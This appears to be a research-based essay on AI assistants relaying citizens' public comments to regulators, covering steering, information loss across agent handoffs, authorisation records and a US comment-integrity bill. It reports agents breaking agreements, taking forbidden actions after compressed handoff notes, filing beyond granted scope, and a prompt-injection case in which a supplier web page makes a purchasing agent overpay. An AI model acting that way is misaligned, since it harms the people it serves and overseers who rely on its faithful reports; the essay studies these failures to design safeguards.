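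The studies disagree about whether AI makes opinions stronger or weaker. Röttger and colleagues found that it made writers seem more extreme, but Abdulhai and colleagues found the reverse in a study where 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on AI were 69 percent more likely to stay neutral than people without it. They had chosen to rely on it, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with. The two results may also differ because the models were given different information. In Röttger's study the model always had the writer's position and made it more forceful, while a model given only a question tends to hedge. A petitioner's letter could therefore turn out bland if she tells her assistant little, or overconfident if she states a side.

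### When is influence help?

People have always formed their views with help from others. Ana might have first heard about the heat pumps from a neighbour, and a form letter from the tenants' group would have given her the whole argument. Jakesch and colleagues cite research showing that friends, family, experts and celebrities all shift people's attitudes. None of these AI experiments compared the assistant with a human adviser, so they don't show that AI moves people more than a persuasive friend does. An official who dismissed Ana's view because an assistant had influenced it would, to be consistent, also have to dismiss views influenced by a union meeting.

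Ana knows which side a campaigner is on, but most people in the experiments didn't notice that their assistant had a side. It's therefore worth requiring assistants to disclose their side, though the failed warnings suggest that this won't protect people much. Scale is a more important difference, because Ana's neighbours push her in various directions, while one popular assistant could push a million people the same way. An official could then mistake the result for a million people reaching the same conclusion separately.

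A helpful assistant also gives the person new information and lets her decide what to do with it. If the assistant tells Ana that heat pumps may lower her bills, and she thinks about it and drops her objection, she has changed her mind for a reason she can explain to the board. But if she just glances at her comment and approves it after the assistant has added that point, the comment gives the assistant's reason rather than hers.

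Researchers could test an assistant for steering without knowing what anyone is thinking. They could give it two invented tenants with the same circumstances and opposite opinions, and compare how well it argues for each. An assistant that writes a strong letter for the supporter and a hedged one for the opponent is steering, even if both tenants approve their letters. Jakesch's assistants would fail this test because they were designed to favor one side.

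It may also matter whether people write down their own thoughts before AI helps. In the happiness study, people who used AI only for information or advice wrote essays as varied as those written without it, though they had chosen to use it that way. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. Ana's assistant could likewise record her remark before offering any facts or drafts, then send it to the board with the finished comment. An official could then compare the two, provided that her words aren't lost or changed in the rest of the delegation chain.

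## What is lost when the petitioner's agents write to the official's agents?

Ana's remark about the heat pumps goes through six hops before the board member votes. Even if nobody in the chain lied, the board member could easily count her as one more person opposed because of the cost. The table shows one way this could happen.

| Hop | What arrives | What has gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Ana to her assistant | "I don't mind heat pumps, but I can't afford higher rent, and I can't go a week without hot water while you install them." | Her reasons, such as having small children to bathe |
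| 2. Assistant to campaign platform | The same text, plus an answer to a compulsory question about her main concern: "cost" | The equal weight of her two conditions |
| 3. Platform to docket | The same text, under the heading "Tenants' concerns about cost" | Her acceptance of heat pumps as the first thing a reader sees |
| 4. Docket to sorting tool | "Oppose: cost" | Her acceptance and both conditions |
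| 5. Sorted groups to summary | "Most tenants oppose the rule, chiefly because of cost." | Any difference between Ana and people who reject heat pumps |
| 6. Summary to board member | The belief that tenants don't want heat pumps | Any hint that changing the rule would satisfy some of them |

The board could have met both of Ana's conditions by limiting rent rises and making landlords supply temporary hot water. A board member who has read only the summary has little reason to think of either measure. If the member votes no, Ana loses a rule she would have accepted with these protections, and if the member votes yes, Ana gets the rule without them.

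*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports the kind of drift that turns "a week without hot water" into "cost", in a test of a system where a language model interviewed the sender, extracted the information and then answered the recipient's questions. Each handover lost or distorted something, and the system kept replacing specific details with general statements. It also presented its own inferences as confidently as what the sender had said.

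A message can also mention a condition without making clear that it is binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents office tasks with an unmet requirement, such as sending out a document that still needed security approval. One agent identified the missing approval, another wrote a handoff note, and a third decided what to do, based mostly on the note. When the note carried the full requirement, the third agent never broke it. After several rounds of compression, 97.2 percent of the notes no longer presented the requirement as binding, and the third agent took the forbidden action 31.9 percent of the time. In one example, the note still mentioned the approval but called it a formality.

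These figures don't show how often real chains fail, because the researchers chose kinds of handoff that were likely to weaken a requirement and simulated all the rounds of compression in a single model response. But Ana's requirement could be weakened in the same way if "I can't go a week without hot water" became "some tenants would prefer shorter interruptions". The summary would still mention hot water, but the board member wouldn't know that a week without it would turn Ana against the rule.

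Keeping a fixed structure with separate fields in the compressed note helped a lot. Only 27.8 percent of these notes lost the binding requirement, and no forbidden actions followed. This supports giving conditions their own line on the form the board's software fills in for each comment.

A decision can be good even when the message behind it was damaged. In another test, Sun and colleagues kept the damaged notes and told the third agent to check for authorisation itself. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent, although 95.3 percent of the notes were still defective. The board might likewise vote the way Ana wanted without having understood her.

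Ana may never find out. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users of AI agents read descriptions of ways that agents mishandle a task. They thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice.

### Three percent at every hop

A simple formula describes how small losses add up. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, suppose that each hop fails to preserve what the person meant with probability *e*. After *k* hops, the share lost is:

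loss = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*

If *e* is 3 percent, the loss is 14.1 percent after five hops and 26.3 percent after ten. For Ana's six hops it is 16.7 percent, so about 167 of every 1,000 tenants would have their meaning damaged.

The 3 percent figure is an illustration, not a measurement. Darapaneni and colleagues call the formula a conceptual model and list how such losses build up in real chains among their open questions. The figure also rests on three assumptions that probably don't hold for a docket.

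The formula treats every hop as equally risky, but copying Ana's text into the docket should lose almost nothing, while a label with only three options removes every condition. Suppose one hop in six loses every condition and the others lose none. The average loss is one sixth per hop, so the formula predicts that 66.5 percent of conditions disappear, when in fact all of them do. Whenever the hops differ, using their average in the formula underestimates the total loss.

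The formula also assumes that the hops fail independently. Suppose each of ten hops, on its own, would garble 3 percent of messages. If they all garble the same messages, the total loss is still 3 percent. If no two hops garble the same message, it is 30 percent. Hops that use similar models probably share weaknesses, so the real total may be well below the 26.3 percent the formula gives. But the losses would then fall mostly on people whose views are conditional or oddly phrased, while simple messages like "I oppose this rule" would get through.

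Finally, the formula assumes that nobody goes back to the person or to an earlier version of the message. An experiment with current models shows how much this matters. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules and ran them in two ways:

- Eight agents each played once, and each left the next one a note of at most 300 characters.
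- One agent played eight times and remembered everything.

All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had done in its fourth game. Even with the two strongest models, only 87 to 89 percent of the facts that were correct in one note were still correct in the next. If 11 percent of facts were lost at every handoff and no later agent rediscovered them, 44 percent would be gone after five handoffs.

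Liu then let the writer of each note read the complete record of earlier games, but kept the 300-character limit. For the two strongest models, this recovered 70 and 82 percent of the loss on the ten games where each had lost most. Giving a new agent the complete record also caused no loss. So most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries, and telling the writer to keep better notes didn't fix it.

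A docket has the same weakness. Suppose 80 of 4,000 comments mention hot water, and the board's software summarises all 4,000 in 40 batches of 100. Each batch contains about two mentions, which a model could reasonably leave out as minor. A second model then can't count the 80 comments from the summaries alone, but it can if it is able to search the original comments.

But this experiment may exaggerate the danger to a single clear comment. Liu found almost no loss in games that the strongest models could work out within two attempts, because the note only had to state the answer. Ana's two conditions are also easy to state, while a pattern spread thinly across 80 comments is more like the hard games.

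### Why a better model later on doesn't help

The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem in information theory, applies to any chain in which each step works only from what the previous step passed on. No step in such a chain can have more information about the person than the step before it. A better model at step 5 may make better use of what it receives, but it can't recover what step 4 dropped. To recover that, someone has to go back to an earlier version of the message or ask the person again.

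*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves that a signal passed along a chain of AI agents weakens with every unreliable handover, because each one multiplies the signal's strength by a number below 1. The chain helps only if some step adds new evidence.

Processing can still be useful despite the theorem. Sorting 4,000 comments adds no information, but it can make them much easier for a busy official to use. A model might also correctly predict that Ana worries about hot water, but the prediction would be based on information about tenants in general.

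The board can repair losses that occur after Ana's comment reaches the docket, but not those that occur before. If the sorting tool or the summary drops her conditions, staff can still find them in her comment. Restoring them can work well. When Sun and colleagues added the full requirement back to damaged notes, the share of agents that recognised it as binding rose from 6.2 to 99.2 percent, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2 percent to none.

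However, if Ana's assistant left out the hot water before filing the comment, the board couldn't discover the omission even by reading the docket perfectly. It would need a record of her original remark, or to ask Ana.

### How 60 percent support can look like 39

Errors at each step can also change the total. Suppose 1,000 tenants comment through AI agents, and 600 of them support the heat pump rule. The agents state the tenant's position correctly 75 percent of the time, and the board's sorting tool classifies 90 percent of comments correctly.

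The agents report 450 of the 600 supporters correctly and misreport 100 of the 400 opponents as supporters, so 550 comments state support. The tool then reads 495 of those as support and misreads 45 of the other 450 as support. The board sees 540 supporters, or 54 percent. Supporters are still a majority, but their margin above 50 percent has shrunk from ten points to four.

If the board knows these error rates, and they're the same for supporters and opponents, it can work back to the truth. The two stages together give the right side for 70 percent of tenants: in 67.5 percent of cases both stages are right, and in 2.5 percent the second error cancels the first. The measured share is therefore:

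measured support = 0.7 × true support + 0.3 × (1 − true support)

Putting in 54 percent gives true support of 60 percent. The correction recovers the total but doesn't identify which tenants the chain got wrong. It also magnifies any other error, so a measurement one point too high makes the corrected figure 2.5 points too high.

Now suppose the agents report every opponent correctly but only 60 percent of supporters. The board's tool is as accurate as before.

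| | Even errors | Errors only about supporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenants who support the rule | 600 | 600 |
| Tenants whose side the agents state correctly | 750 | 760 |
| Comments that state support | 550 | 360 |
| Comments the board's tool reads as support | 540 | 388 |

The board sees 38.8 percent support, so the majority has flipped, even though the agents are right about slightly more tenants than before. If the board wrongly assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions and applies the earlier correction, its estimate will fall further, to 22 percent.

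Errors could easily lean this way. If 240 of the 600 supporters accept the rule with conditions, as Ana does, and their agents write those conditions up as objections, the result is the right-hand column. Collecting more comments wouldn't help, because comments from a hundred thousand tenants with the same agents would also show 38.8 percent support, and the larger sample would only make the board more confident in that figure.

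The board could still recover the 60 percent if it knew the separate error rates for supporters and opponents. To measure those, it would have to ask some tenants what they actually wanted.

### Agents that pass on tasks, and agents that bargain

The errors in these examples are invented, but researchers have watched AI agents make similar ones. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on looking up facts such as the year a book came out. Each model either searched the web itself or had to delegate every search to another copy of itself. On facts from before the models' training ended, both methods were right 77 percent of the time. On newer facts, direct search was right 75 percent of the time and delegation 66 percent.

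One cause was that the delegating model added its own assumptions to the request. When someone asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its helper to look up a song with the same name. The helper correctly gave the song's release year, 2015, so checking its work against its instructions would not have revealed the mistake.

No model learned about Ana's circumstances in training, just as none learned the newer facts. An assistant might assume she has the usual complaint and tell the platform's agent that she's worried about the price of heat pumps, when she's worried about her rent. The platform's agent would then file the wrong objection, even though it accurately recorded what the assistant told it.

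Helpers also failed to report problems. When a web page refused access, models answered 73 percent of the affected questions correctly if they searched directly, compared with 54 percent when they had to delegate. A model that searched directly could see the refusal and try elsewhere, but a delegating model saw only its helper's final answer. However, Qwen, the smallest model in the test, did better in six of eight comparisons when it had to delegate.

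Petitioning could also turn into bargaining, if the board's agent starts asking the tenants' agents what they would accept. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested how well agents do this, in a game that worked as follows:

1. Two agents shared a stock of resources, and each had private projects that needed different amounts of them.
2. They exchanged up to five messages each.
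3. They then chose separately what to take. If together they asked for more than the stock, neither got anything.

Every model in the experiment could find the best joint plan when it worked alone with all the information. When two copies of the same model had to agree on a plan, they reached the best result in only 33 percent of rounds where their goals conflicted and 70 percent where their goals were compatible. Without messages between the agents, the rates were only 7.5 and 39.7 percent.

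Some agents agreed on a plan and then didn't follow it. Across all pairings, the agents asked for more than the stock in 15.7 percent of rounds, and an AI judge found a broken agreement in 41.7 percent of those rounds. Others took equal shares when an unequal split would have been better for both. Ana's assistant could settle for three and a half days without hot water because that's halfway between none and seven, when she would have accepted a full week in August in return for a firm limit on her rent.

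More information didn't solve this problem. When Yao and colleagues showed one pair of models each other's projects from the start, the models overdrew the stock less often, but they weren't more likely to find the best plan and were more likely to stick with a poor one. The experiment used small or older models, and the strongest current ones might bargain better. Both sides in the game also had equal power, whereas Ana can't opt out of dealing with a housing board.

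### How each side may adapt to the other's software

Models may also favour machine-written text over human writing. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose products, academic papers and films from descriptions, some written by people and others by models. The models tended to choose the items that a model had described. Those models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on software that reads public comments. In the consumer complaints experiment described earlier, rewording a complaint seldom changed an AI system's decision.

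Even a slight preference for chatbot-written comments could matter if the board's tool chooses which comments to quote. A comment that a tenant wrote herself would be less likely to appear in the summary, which would give her a reason to let an assistant write the next one. The board could test for this by giving its tool the same points in a tenant's own words and in a chatbot's, then comparing how often each version appears in the summary.

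Petitioners can adapt on purpose too. If assistants learn that past summaries omitted conditional comments but counted flat objections, Ana's assistant might start her comment with "I oppose this rule unless". The board would then notice her comment but count it as opposition. Assistants working for keen supporters would learn to leave out their doubts for the same reason. Once the board realised that almost every comment took an extreme position, it would discount strong language, and people who actually held extreme views would have to sound even more extreme.

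A well-funded campaign could do this more systematically by running thousands of drafts through the same model the board uses and submitting the versions that feature most prominently in the resulting summaries. A submission's prominence in the board's summary would then partly reflect how much testing the campaign could afford.

A comment might contain instructions for the board's model, such as an order to ignore comments from landlords. Darapaneni and colleagues give an invented example in which a company's AI purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows the instruction and overpays by 20 percent on forty orders before anyone reviews them.

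Keeping the prompts secret until the comment period closes would make the board's software harder to game, but honest assistants would also have to guess what the board can read. A published form would better preserve people's conditions, with separate fields for the side a person takes, her conditions, her reasons and her own words. Ana's assistant could then adapt to the board's software by filling in the conditions field instead of calling her an opponent. The form wouldn't stop anyone from exaggerating, and it would still need a field for whatever its designers hadn't thought of.

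### Proposals for safer handovers

Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that each agent in a long chain like Ana's receive only the permissions it needs for its part of the task. The campaign platform, for example, might have permission to submit Ana's comment but not to reword it.

Tomašev and colleagues also want an agent to delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and otherwise to divide the task further. In Ana's chain, software can compare two versions of her text to check that the platform submitted it unchanged, but no such test can establish that a two-page summary is fair to 4,000 tenants. Dividing the work would at least separate the steps software can check from those that need a person's judgement, but they accept that people can disagree about subjective tasks even when the criteria are precise.

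A third proposal, from Tomašev and colleagues, is that agents should stop and check with a person when a request is ambiguous. Agents tend to carry out any request that doesn't break a firm rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through several of them unchallenged. Checking might have preserved Ana's conditions. When the platform asked for her one main concern, her assistant could have told her that the question didn't fit her answer and asked what to do.

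Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, suggests a way to decide when to ask a person for consent again. When robots delegate jobs to other robots, the conditions and limits on the person's original consent can get lost. The proposed risk score rises with how hard the action is to undo, how long ago the person agreed, how many handovers there have been and how vague the consent was. Above a certain score, the system goes back to the person. Ana's "tell the board" was vague, and a platform might file her comment weeks later, so her message would score fairly high. The idea is untested, and Haklidir says choosing the weights and the threshold will take experiments.

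Asking Ana too often would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. If she gets six messages about one comment, she may approve them all without reading them. It would make sense to ask her only when a handoff between agents changes her words or fits her view into fewer categories.

### What a log would have shown in 2017

AI agents can keep much better records than the firms behind the fake net neutrality comments did. An invoice could show that a client had paid for a million consents, but not how any of them came about. An agent's log can record when each step happened, the text before and after it, the model's instructions, and whether the person saw the draft.

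Logs like these would have shortened the 2017 investigation. A genuine campaign would have left a separate trail for each person, from the advertisement to the click, while LCX Digital's copying of stolen records would have left one large import. A data scientist had to infer from the text of 1.3 million differently worded comments that they all came from one template. A log could have shown this directly. In Ana's case, the log would show that the word "cost" first appeared at hop 2, in answer to a question she never saw.

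A log shows less about why a model did something than about what it did. If the board asks its sorting tool why it labelled Ana's comment "oppose", it will get a plausible explanation, but Tomašev and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes out doesn't always match what happened inside it. The log can show that someone tapped a button on Ana's phone to approve a draft, but not whether she read it first.

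Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the work of the agent it hired and pass a signed report up the chain. The client relies on the middle agent's ability to inspect the subcontractor, and a trusted third party certifies the middle agent's checks. The worst weakness is at the start of the chain, because a signature shows who vouched for a record and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the record was true. LCX could have signed the false list it sent.

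Having separate companies keep separate logs would help. If the campaign platform recorded a comment from Ana's assistant but the assistant's own log didn't, the mismatch would be a reason to investigate. To avoid a mismatch, a forger would have to run both companies or get both to cooperate. Darapaneni and colleagues similarly argue that at least one point in a chain should check against an independent source, since otherwise one agent only monitors another.

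## Can an agent prove that a real person authorised it?

Ana's assistant can log when someone taps "approve" on her phone, but the housing board has only the company's word that the log is accurate. The board would be better off with a proof that arrives with the comment and that its own software can check.

People use the word "verified" for at least four different claims about a comment:

1. A human pressed the button.
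2. The sender is a distinct real person, who isn't also behind other comments in the docket.
3. That person lives in the area the rule affects.
4. That person approved this message.

One man can type a thousand comments under invented names, so checking that a human submitted each comment does not establish how many people were involved. A letter can also carry the name of a real local tenant who never saw it, so confirming her identity and address does not establish that she authorised it. The table shows which claims each method supports.

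| Method | What it gives evidence of | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAPTCHA | A human pressed the button | Who it was, and how many times they did it |
| Email confirmation | Someone with access to a mailbox clicked a link | Whether they have other mailboxes, and where they live |
| Identity check | A real person has this name, and perhaps this address | Whether they approved this message |
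| Personhood credential | The sender holds a credential that each person can get only once | Their name, where they live and what they approved |
| Signed authorisation record | Whoever controls a key approved this text or these limits | Whether they are a distinct local person, and whether they read it |

Software can now get past many CAPTCHAs, and CAPTCHAs also obstruct honest delegation. An assistant that follows the rules will stop at a puzzle meant to keep software out, even though Ana asked it to file her comment.

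Email confirmation is useful if the agency sends the email itself and includes the full comment. In 2017 LCX Digital copied people's details from stolen records, but it probably couldn't access their email. If the FCC had held back each comment until someone clicked a link, most of the victims would have received a puzzling email and ignored it. But a campaign can create email accounts for people it has invented, so confirmation works better against stolen names than invented ones. If Ana's assistant can read her email, it can also click the link for her.

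An identity check compares a person with a document or a database. It can support the claim about residence only if the recorded address is current, and it often isn't for tenants who have just moved. Checks that compare a selfie with an identity card are also becoming easier to fool with AI-generated images.

### One credential for each person

A *personhood credential* is a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for such a system. The issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential, and each website must receive only a site-specific pseudonym that nobody can link to the person's activity elsewhere, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

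Ana might get her credential by showing a document at a city office, which would check that she didn't already have a credential. When she comments, her phone sends the board a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves mathematically that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. If she tried to comment again as someone else, the board would see the same pseudonym and count her once. An ordinary digital identity card, such as Estonia's, can be used to sign contracts online but isn't designed to hide who is signing.

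Adler and colleagues mention public comment systems among the services that AI-driven deception could overwhelm. Their proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, which was true in 2024. AI has since become much better at finding weaknesses in cryptographic schemes, so an issuer would need to be able to replace a broken scheme quickly.

They also want several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust. This is a sensible protection against a single powerful issuer, but it makes people harder to count. If the board accepts credentials from three issuers and each gives Ana one, she can appear as three people, and 1,000 tenants could appear as 3,000. The board could accept only one issuer, but then everyone would have to trust it.

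A personhood credential also can't show what its holder approved. If Ana lets her assistant use hers, the board will know that the comment is linked to one real person, but not whether that person has seen it.

### How a signed authorisation could work

An *authorisation record* is a record that a person agreed to a particular message, or agreed to let an agent speak for them within stated limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes the technical basis for one, which extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing protocols for logging in and granting access. People use these protocols when they let a calendar app read their flight bookings from an airline.

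Their design has three *tokens*, which are small signed data files. One comes from a login provider and identifies the user, and another describes the AI agent. The user signs the third, the *delegation token*, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires.

A digital signature uses two keys. Ana's phone signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with her public key. The phone doesn't need to sign the whole comment. It can sign a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the text, which changes if anyone alters a single word. Applied to Ana's comment, the process could run like this:

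1. Her assistant shows her the exact text and the limits on what it may do. She corrects the text if necessary and approves it.
2. Her phone computes the hash, adds it to a record of the limits, and signs the record.
3. The assistant passes the text and the record to the campaign platform, with a further signed permission that covers only submitting the comment.
4. The platform submits the text, the record and the permission to the board.
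5. The board's system recomputes the hash to check that nobody has changed the text. It then checks the signatures, the expiry date, and that each agent stayed within the limits it received.
6. The board keeps Ana's original words next to any label or summary that its software produces.

Haklidir proposes a format for recording consent given to robots that would suit the limits in step 2. Its fields cover the person, the permitted actions, the place, the period, any exclusions, and whether the robot may pass the job on, which defaults to "no". Ana's record could allow one comment, on the heat pump docket only, until the comment period closes. It could also exclude rewording and let the assistant pass the job to the platform for submission only.

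Each later agent may receive the same authority or less, but never more. Haklidir measures breaches of this rule as the share of an agent's activity that falls outside the original permission:

scope creep = 1 − (permitted actions taken ÷ all actions taken)

If the platform files Ana's comment on the heat pumps under three unrelated proposals as well, its scope creep is 1 − 1/4, or 75 percent, because she authorised only one of the four filings. The housing board can't detect the other three, since it sees only its own docket, where everything looks correct. The signed record therefore has to name that docket so that the other three bodies can reject the comment.

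Agents may also misunderstand the limits they receive. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent restate the limits in a structured form, which the first agent or the user approves before any work starts. For example, the platform might reply that it will submit the text unchanged to one docket by 30 June.

This works well for deadlines and dockets, which ordinary software can check. An instruction such as "don't agree to anything that could raise my rent" is much harder to check, because two agents can reasonably interpret it differently. South and colleagues conclude that natural-language limits aren't reliable enough on their own. It's therefore safer for the person to approve the exact words of a petition.

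That doesn't have to mean interrupting Ana constantly. Tomašev and colleagues treat drafting an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible. Her assistant could draft freely and ask her only before filing, since other people can copy a comment as soon as it appears on a public docket.

South and colleagues also suggest that websites direct AI agents to a separate interface. The board could require a signed record there and keep its ordinary form for people who write their own comments. Ana's assistant would no longer need to get past a CAPTCHA.

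### What payment systems can teach

Shops face a similar problem when an AI agent tries to buy something, because they need to know that the customer agreed to pay. *Provable Authority* (2026) summarises several protocols for this. Visa's lets merchants authenticate the agent, and one from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is the closest to an authorisation record. It records the user's permission as a signed *mandate*, uses a hash to tie the mandate to the contents of the transaction, and returns a receipt.

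A genuine mandate can still cause trouble if someone reuses it. A platform could submit Ana's signed comment fifty times, and every signature would be valid. *Provable Authority* cites Lan and colleagues' addition to Google's protocol, which makes each mandate work only once. This is hard because two copies that arrive at the same moment can both pass the check before the system marks either as used. To prevent this, *Provable Authority* reserves the agent's remaining allowance before issuing a single-use credential. It also checks that the permission is still current, so an agent couldn't use permission that Ana withdrew yesterday.

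Payments are easier to police than petitions, though, because a payment can be checked against a spending limit, and no such number shows whether a comment is faithful to Ana's view. A wrong payment also loses her money and appears on her bank statement, but nobody sends her a list of the comments filed in her name, so a receipt matters even more for petitions. The board should send the receipt directly to Ana, with the text it received, because a dishonest assistant could hide a receipt sent only to it.

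The law is also less strict about authorisation in commerce. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a customer can be bound by an agent who reasonably appeared to have permission, even if the customer never gave it. This helps trade because sellers don't have to investigate every buyer's agent. But if a housing board relied on appearances in the same way, it would treat a forged comment as the opinion of the person it impersonated.

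### How a valid signature can mislead

The arrangement depends on who controls the private key. South and colleagues want the user to sign the delegation token, but they also say that registration could happen in the background when someone creates an assistant, and that AI companies could run the login service. That would be convenient, but if the company also holds Ana's private key, it can sign for her without asking. The board would then be relying on the company's word, much as the FCC relied on the lead generators' in 2017. It would be safer to keep the key on Ana's phone and require her fingerprint to use it. An "approve" button wouldn't be enough, because an assistant that can operate her screen could tap it.

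Ana may also approve a comment without reading it. Röttger and colleagues found that people usually leave an AI's draft unchanged. A signature would make every such draft look deliberate. Asking for approval more often could make people read even less carefully, which South and colleagues call *prompt fatigue*. They recommend fixed rules for routine actions and asking the user only about unusual or sensitive ones.

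Some mistakes will get through anyway, so people need a way to correct them. South and colleagues point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 US states have adopted. It can offer relief to someone who makes an error while dealing with an electronic agent that provides no reasonable way to fix it. A petition isn't a contract, but the board could similarly let Ana correct or withdraw her comment until the vote.

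Blanket approval creates a different problem. The British service that files an objection to every housing project could attach a valid signature to each objection, because its users agreed to that. The signature would show that a user had authorised the objection, but not that she had heard of the project. Authorisation records should state whether the person approved the specific text or only a set of limits, and officials should count the two separately. A total of 5,000 authorised objections would be misleading if 4,800 came from standing instructions.

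People can also sell or lend their credentials. A limit of one credential per person still helps, because a campaign that wants to look like 5,000 tenants has to recruit 5,000 people, which would probably cost more than inventing consents did in 2017. But a signature looks the same whether the signer believed in the message, took ten dollars, or had her landlord standing beside her. A man who looks after his mother's phone and knows her passcode could also sign in her place.

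### Anonymity, documents and retaliation

Requiring proof of identity can deter or exclude the people with the most to lose. A tenant who reports dangerous wiring may fear eviction if her landlord can see her name in the docket. Someone without a current document or a suitable phone may be unable to comment at all. The issues that Adler and colleagues say a personhood system must handle carefully include equal access, free expression, the power of issuers and websites, and attacks and errors.

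Excluding people can do more damage than the totals show. Suppose 1,000 tenants want to comment on the heat pump rule, and 100 of them lack an acceptable document. Of the other 900, 60 percent support the rule, compared with 20 percent of the 100. Support among all 1,000 is 56 percent, but the board would measure 60 percent if it required documents. It would not hear from 80 opponents or learn why their group objected so much more often, even though it might consider the four-point error minor.

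In 2021, ACUS advised agencies that run their own commenting sites to consider a tool such as reCAPTCHA to verify that a commenter is human. It did not recommend identity checks, and a footnote distinguishes such software from technologies that "force commenters to prove their identities".

ACUS relied mainly on after-the-fact remedies for false attribution. It recommended that people be able to report comments they didn't submit, even after the deadline, and ask the agency to remove the comments or take their names off them. The agency should record in the docket that it has done so. This would have helped only those victims of 2017 who found the comments.

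Anonymity also makes some testimony harder for the agency to weigh. Nina Mendelson's examples include testimony from people who live near a pipeline and from tribal members who describe the spiritual importance of public land.

Privacy-preserving designs are meant to avoid this choice by letting people prove one fact without revealing others. Besides personhood credentials, South and colleagues discuss *verifiable credentials*, a web standard that allows this *selective disclosure*. Ana could prove that she lives in the city without giving her name or street. This would also reduce a risk in their main design, where the login provider could track which services her agent uses and so learn which proposals she comments on.

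Even with these designs, proof that someone lives in a particular building with twelve flats nearly identifies her, and a comment that mentions her three small children might too. A pseudonym also makes a preference less legible, unless the board has a reply address that forwards questions to Ana without revealing who she is.

Making proof optional would avoid most of the exclusion. If the board wants to say how many residents hold a view, it could report comments with proof of residence and approval separately from the rest. Officials would have to avoid treating the unproven comments as fake, since some would come from the people with the strongest reasons to stay anonymous.

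### What H.R. 9643 would check

Congress is considering a much simpler requirement. Clay Higgins, a Republican from Louisiana, introduced H.R. 9643, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), on 13 July 2026. The House Oversight Committee approved an amended version by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July, the latest step listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). According to Legis1, the vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour.

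The amended version is apparently the chairman's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026). It would require agencies to:

- verify "to the greatest extent possible", when an electronic comment arrives, whether a human being submitted it;
- determine where practicable whether it is a mass comment, and label the public copies if so;
- adopt a policy within a year on how they post and consider mass and computer-generated comments.

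The White House budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance on how to do this. GAO would report within two years on how to identify computer-generated comments, how common they are and how common they are likely to be five years later. The bill doesn't require a label for these comments. It also states that it doesn't affect how agencies consider mass comments.

The version that Higgins introduced in the House would also have let agencies post a single copy of each mass comment if they labelled it with the number of copies received. The substitute drops both provisions. The label would have partly met ACUS's advice to report copies separately.

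Higgins's original text was nearly identical to a 2024 House draft of an earlier bill, H.R. 7528. The House passed that bill on 6 May 2024, according to The Lobby's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024). The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee then approved an amended version by 9 votes to 0, according to its *Committee Record* (2024). FastDemocracy's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024) reports that the bill reached the Senate's calendar on 17 December. It had not become law when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

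The human check in H.R. 9643 addresses only the first of the five facts, that a real person exists, and only partly. It would show that some human submitted the comment, but not that the person named on it exists. The mass-comment label helps a little with the fifth fact, because readers who see it will know that an organiser probably supplied the argument. The bill doesn't address whether the named person authorised the message, which side she takes, how much she cares or where she lives, and it doesn't cover false attribution.

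In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins says the problem came to light when identical comments turned out to come from "false profiles", with one person sending the same comment many times. The bill's check wouldn't necessarily catch that person, because they are human. It also wouldn't necessarily have stopped the fake comments that Media Bridge uploaded in bulk in 2017, since a human could have uploaded the file.

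The bill might cause more trouble for Ana. It defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes primarily from software, so her comment wouldn't count as one if the two conditions were hers. But if her assistant files it, an agency could conclude that no human submitted it. The bill doesn't say whether filing through an authorised agent counts as submission by a human, or what should happen to comments that fail the check, so both would depend on the guidance and each agency's policy.

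## What can an official learn by asking people directly?

In 2025, the South Coast air district received more than 20,000 emails opposing its gas heater rules. It had names and contact details, but no signed authorisation records. GovTech reports that the district's cybersecurity team asked some of the people named whether they had submitted a comment or authorised someone else to send one. A *call-back check* does this systematically by contacting a random sample of the people named on messages and asking whether they sent or approved them.

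### Three denials in five replies

The district contacted 172 people, its spokesperson told Takemura. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent letters and three knew nothing about them. The district said these replies were too few to judge the whole batch.

Even if the five were a random sample of everyone named on the emails, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of false messages would run from about 15 to 95 percent. If only 15 percent were false, about one in 40 samples of five would contain three or more denials, and if 95 percent were false, three or fewer would be about as rare.

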